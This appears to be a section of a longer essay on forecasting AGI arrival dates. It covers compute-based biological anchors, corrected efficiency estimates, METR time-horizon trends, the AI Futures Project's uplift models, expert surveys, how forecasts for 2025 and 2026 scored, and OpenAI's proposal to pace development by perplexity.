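The company Translated had billions of timed edits to extrapolate from, and its forecast date still slipped. Forecasters of advanced AI are trying to predict when systems that nobody has built will arrive, and since 2020 many have used computing power as their starting point. Most are forecasting some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, though their exact definitions differ.

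### From a brain to the 2050s

The best-known of these forecasts is Cotra's report on biological anchors. Open Philanthropy had asked Cotra when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The blog's 2026 retrospective supplies most of the figures below:

1. Cotra estimated the compute that training would require. Besides the anchors from a human lifetime and from evolution, several assumed a network with about the brain's processing power. These differed in how long the network has to work before it finds out whether it has succeeded. A task that lasts a day takes 86,400 times as much compute per attempt as one that lasts a second, so this choice alone can move the requirement by almost five orders of magnitude.
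2. Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10^23 operations to train, which left a gap of roughly twelve orders of magnitude.
3. If effective compute kept growing by the assumed factor of 3.6 a year, the gap would close in 2042. Cotra expected growth to slow as budgets neared their ceiling and hardware gains levelled off, so the forecast centred on the 2050s.

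In 2022 Cotra moved the date to 2040, partly because AI might by then be helping with AI research. Tom Davidson built that possibility into the model in 2023, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043.

### Which inputs proved wrong

In 2025, John Crox checked the inputs to Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts against data from Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten relies on his assessment. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and hardware prices, but they left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Their largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to improve by 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure is 200%, which means that efficiency triples each year.

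Cotra had warned that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other input. Her main source was a study of image-recognition networks, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years. She reasoned that researchers can optimise a narrow benchmark directly, whereas nobody yet had a transformative model to optimise. Later research suggested the opposite adjustment, because efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet found the easy gains.

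The table shows how much each correction matters for a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, if growth stays constant.

| Assumption | Compute, yearly factor | Efficiency, yearly factor | Combined | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's inputs | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 22 |
| Efficiency at the image study's rate | 2.8 | 1.7 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 |
| Efficiency corrected | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13 |
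| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 12 |

Lengthening the halving time made Cotra's forecast only about four years later. Most of the error came from using image recognition as a guide to the largest language models. Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030.

The 2030 date could still be wrong. Nobody has built AGI and Cotra's date has not arrived, so the retrospective can only compare an old forecast with newer ones. So far, we can check the forecast's inputs but not its anchor, except that AI models already do most tasks that take people seconds, which shows that training on the shortest tasks is not enough. A fairer criticism is that Cotra understated the uncertainty. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that her model used single values for efficiency and prices where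 it should have used ranges.

Even the corrected efficiency figure is uncertain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each year's public data and with each year's published methods from 2019 to 2025. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, less than half of what the 2017 Transformer took. Better data cut the compute required 12-fold, and better model design cut it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or a factor of 1.9 a year, well short of a tripling. The gains may be larger in large models. But if most of the gains come from data, forecasts of "algorithmic" progress depend mainly on the supply of good text.

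### Yudkowsky's objection

In a 2021 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI safety, argued that the method was unsound. The amount of computing a brain does has no causal link to the amount an AI needs, because the two may use it in entirely different ways. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but the date when computers could draw 20 watts would not be a sensible forecast for AGI. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation obsolete. People learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and a steady yearly gain in efficiency is a poor description of that change.

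Machine translation gives some support to both arguments. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was far above what a good translation program needs, and forecasters could not have predicted neural systems from the scaling curves for statistical ones.

In an imagined dialogue, Yudkowsky had Open Philanthropy reply that its model fits past progress well, but admitted that he could not predict how it would explain this. Commenting on the exchange in a passage reproduced in *Bio Anchors*, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thought the model accounted for ordinary scientific progress but not for a change of paradigm. He also thought that Yudkowsky's first two arguments mostly added uncertainty, while a third suggested that AGI would probably arrive earlier than forecast, because researchers will look for a quicker route if the known one takes until the 2050s.

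By 2026 Alexander had concluded that Yudkowsky was right about the direction, although the new paradigm had not appeared. Deep learning had instead succeeded sooner. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes the speed-up to test-time compute, the extra computing a model does while working on an answer. Alexander had noticed that change too, but considered it too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude.

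Cotra's evolution anchor was supposed to be safer because evolution did produce intelligence, which made its total compute close to an upper limit. *A Review of the Bio Anchors Report* raises a good objection. Matching that compute helps only if developers can name a set of designs that includes one that works and is small enough to search, and nobody knows how to do that.

### Extrapolating what models can do

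METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability directly. It times people on a large set of mostly software tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's 50% time horizon.

The horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has recently shortened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so growing from a one-hour horizon to a one-month horizon takes 7.4 doublings. That would take 4.2 years at the historical rate and 2.7 years at the 2025 rate.

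The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

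It is also unclear how well the tasks represent real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, so adding 20 months to a forecast would not be enough.

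METR's newest results suggest that AI has progressed fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

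#### Models that combine both approaches

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, uses task length to estimate a compute requirement. The first milestone it forecasts is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model estimated the time horizon such a system would have and the effective compute needed to reach it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows the right horizon, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo's own estimate relies heavily on judgement. He cut the required horizon from three years to one because a new model had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

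In August 2026 the group added a simpler method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers:

months to wait = doubling time × log2[(uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The wait is then 5 × log2(19), or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The present uplift is uncertain. An experiment by METR found 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to autumn 2027. Because the growth is so fast, an error in the starting figure has a limited effect on the date, but the forecast depends heavily on that growth continuing.

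After weighing all their methods, the three authors gave medians of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland, whose median was the latest, put a 10% chance on October 2070 or later.

Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A company reaches this milestone when it would prefer its AI systems alone to the world's best human researchers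 without AI. METR's estimate for this one company moved the forecasts more than any other evidence, and the group couldn't say with confidence why their model had failed to predict the speedup.

### Panels and individual experts

Expert panels give much later dates. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 2047 for when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That was 13 years earlier than the median in the 2022 survey. But their median estimate for when every occupation would be fully automatable was 2116, although the two questions sound nearly the same.

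The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts and proven forecasters in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs at most five times as much as a person. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether such predictions can be scored, reports that the median forecast was 2050.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI much sooner. In 2025 he gave it a 50% chance of arriving within three years, according to the predictions that jessicata collects every year on LessWrong.

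| Forecaster | Made | Target | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050s | Compute |
| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | Compute and judgement |
| Researcher survey | 2023 | Every task, better and cheaper | 2047 | Expert intuition |
| Legg | 2025 | AGI | 50% within three years | Expert intuition |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Spring 2026 | 90% of non-physical work | 2050 | Expert intuition |
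| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Measured trends, compute and judgement |

Some of this spread comes from the definitions, since an AI could take over AI research years before it could do 90% of office work at an acceptable price. But definitions can't explain all of it. Anyone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 but doesn't expect most other mental work to be automated until 2050 has to explain why those researchers would need 23 years to automate it.

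### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 scored

In a survey at the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the following year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| At the end of 2025 | When asked | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
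| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasts are good on benchmarks but poor on AI's effects on the world. They also don't show whose date for AGI to believe. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and the half with later dates scored slightly but not significantly better. Cotra came third out of the 421, a few years after publishing a forecast that now looks about twenty years too late. Skill at forecasting a measured score a year ahead evidently doesn't help much in predicting a distant milestone.

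At first, AI progress was slower than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this estimate to 75% in July and to 70 to 90% in August. By November they thought AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Individual predictions for 2025 were also mostly too optimistic, according to jessicata. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, but the best result was 37.2%. People who publish such predictions tend to be those who expect a lot from the near future, jessicata notes. The annual *State of AI Report* graded its own ten predictions for the year to October 2026 as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. It then predicted AGI in 2027 without defining it, and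 Lee complains that this makes the prediction impossible to grade.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that most groups underestimated progress, the opposite of jessicata's results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it the most, but AI experts did too. Only company leaders expected progress too soon, and reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given good forecasts. Todd's period includes most of 2026, when progress accelerated, which probably explains much of the difference from jessicata's results. Todd's findings also make the 2050 median somewhat less credible, because the panel that produced it includes superforecasters.

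### Perplexity as a yardstick

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This measure of progress is closely related to the scaling curves for translation. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

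OpenAI published its scores as log-perplexity, the same quantity as the loss in the translation experiments. The score depends on the probability a model assigns to the actual next word. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the model is given "I really like" and the next word is "chocolate".

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% assigned to the right fragment. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68.

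Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores, which fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the first rate and about five months at the second. But the test used a small amount of text, all from OpenAI's own code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports concerns that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into fragments, and that the graph's shape is an artefact.

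GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were released almost three years apart and have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining, mostly from reasoning models. This supports the LessWrong reply to Alexander. During those years, compute spent on predicting text was a poor guide to what models could do, so part of the tripling in "efficiency" used to correct Cotra's forecast may come from a kind of training that her model didn't include.

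Jared Kaplan, whose work on loss curves the translation researchers had borrowed, responded for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper published Anthropic's own curve and called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3, which had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. It also relays Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

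Pachocki had acknowledged that gap and three others, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular dangers, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat, for example with a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

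The most serious problem for forecasters is that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, as Yudkowsky noted in response to the graph. Translation researchers had a similar problem, because they could predict loss but not when readers would accept the output. OpenAI also plotted its scores against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which would also help forecasters estimate an anchor.

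### How far the comparison with translation holds

#### The goal

Promises like Dostert's were hard to score even though translation had an agreed goal. AGI has no agreed definition, and an anchor is the compute required for a specific capability, so compute is less informative about AGI than it was about translation. Narrower targets reduce this problem because they can be checked. For example, a company's own hiring and firing could show whether it has an Automated Coder, while nothing comparable could show whether a machine is "generally intelligent".

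#### Human work to learn from

Translation programs learned from millions of finished translations. General models learn from even more human writing, but little of it fully records how someone ran a laboratory or chose a line of research over several years. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and much of coding, reinforcement learning can replace the missing examples, and developers can use more compute to give models more practice. Compute may predict progress on these tasks better than it did for translation, because the supply of human examples no longer limits progress, but it predicts less about tasks that depend on judgement. METR's results are consistent with this difference, though models also learn some judgement from practising on checkable tasks, and nobody has measured how much.

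#### Who pays for the compute

Until the late 2010s, translation researchers mostly used computers that had become cheap for other reasons, and machines able to train the 2017 Transformer existed for more than a decade before anyone trained it. AI companies now buy hardware to train models and use it as soon as it arrives. Compute is therefore more informative for forecasting, because the delay between having enough compute and using it is shorter, and plans for data centres give forecasters a few years' notice, which is one reason Cotra's spending forecast held up.

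Deliberate spending on computing power can also stop, whereas Moore's law did not depend on what anyone thought of machine translation. The chief scientists of two leading AI companies are now publicly discussing how to pace development. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows it on purpose. If companies or governments do, those forecasts will go untested, like Moravec's forecasts for a research programme that no government started.

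#### AI that speeds up AI research

The usual formula for a compute-anchored date divides by a constant growth rate. This was reasonable for translation, because no translation program helped to design its successor, but it may not be reasonable for AI, which could. A milestone that is six years away at the historical pace is three years away at a steady double speed. If the speed starts at double and then keeps doubling every year, the milestone is about 20 months away.

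Forecasts from past compute trends will then give dates that are too late, by an amount that can't be calculated from those trends. Compute still matters because automated researchers need it for experiments, as human ones do, and a shortage could hold them back however many there are. But the forecast now depends most on how much AI speeds up research, which was also the figure with the widest range. METR's estimate of the speedup factor at Anthropic runs from 1.3 to 3. For programmers alone, the figures run from 1.04 in an experiment to 4 in a survey of a company's own staff.
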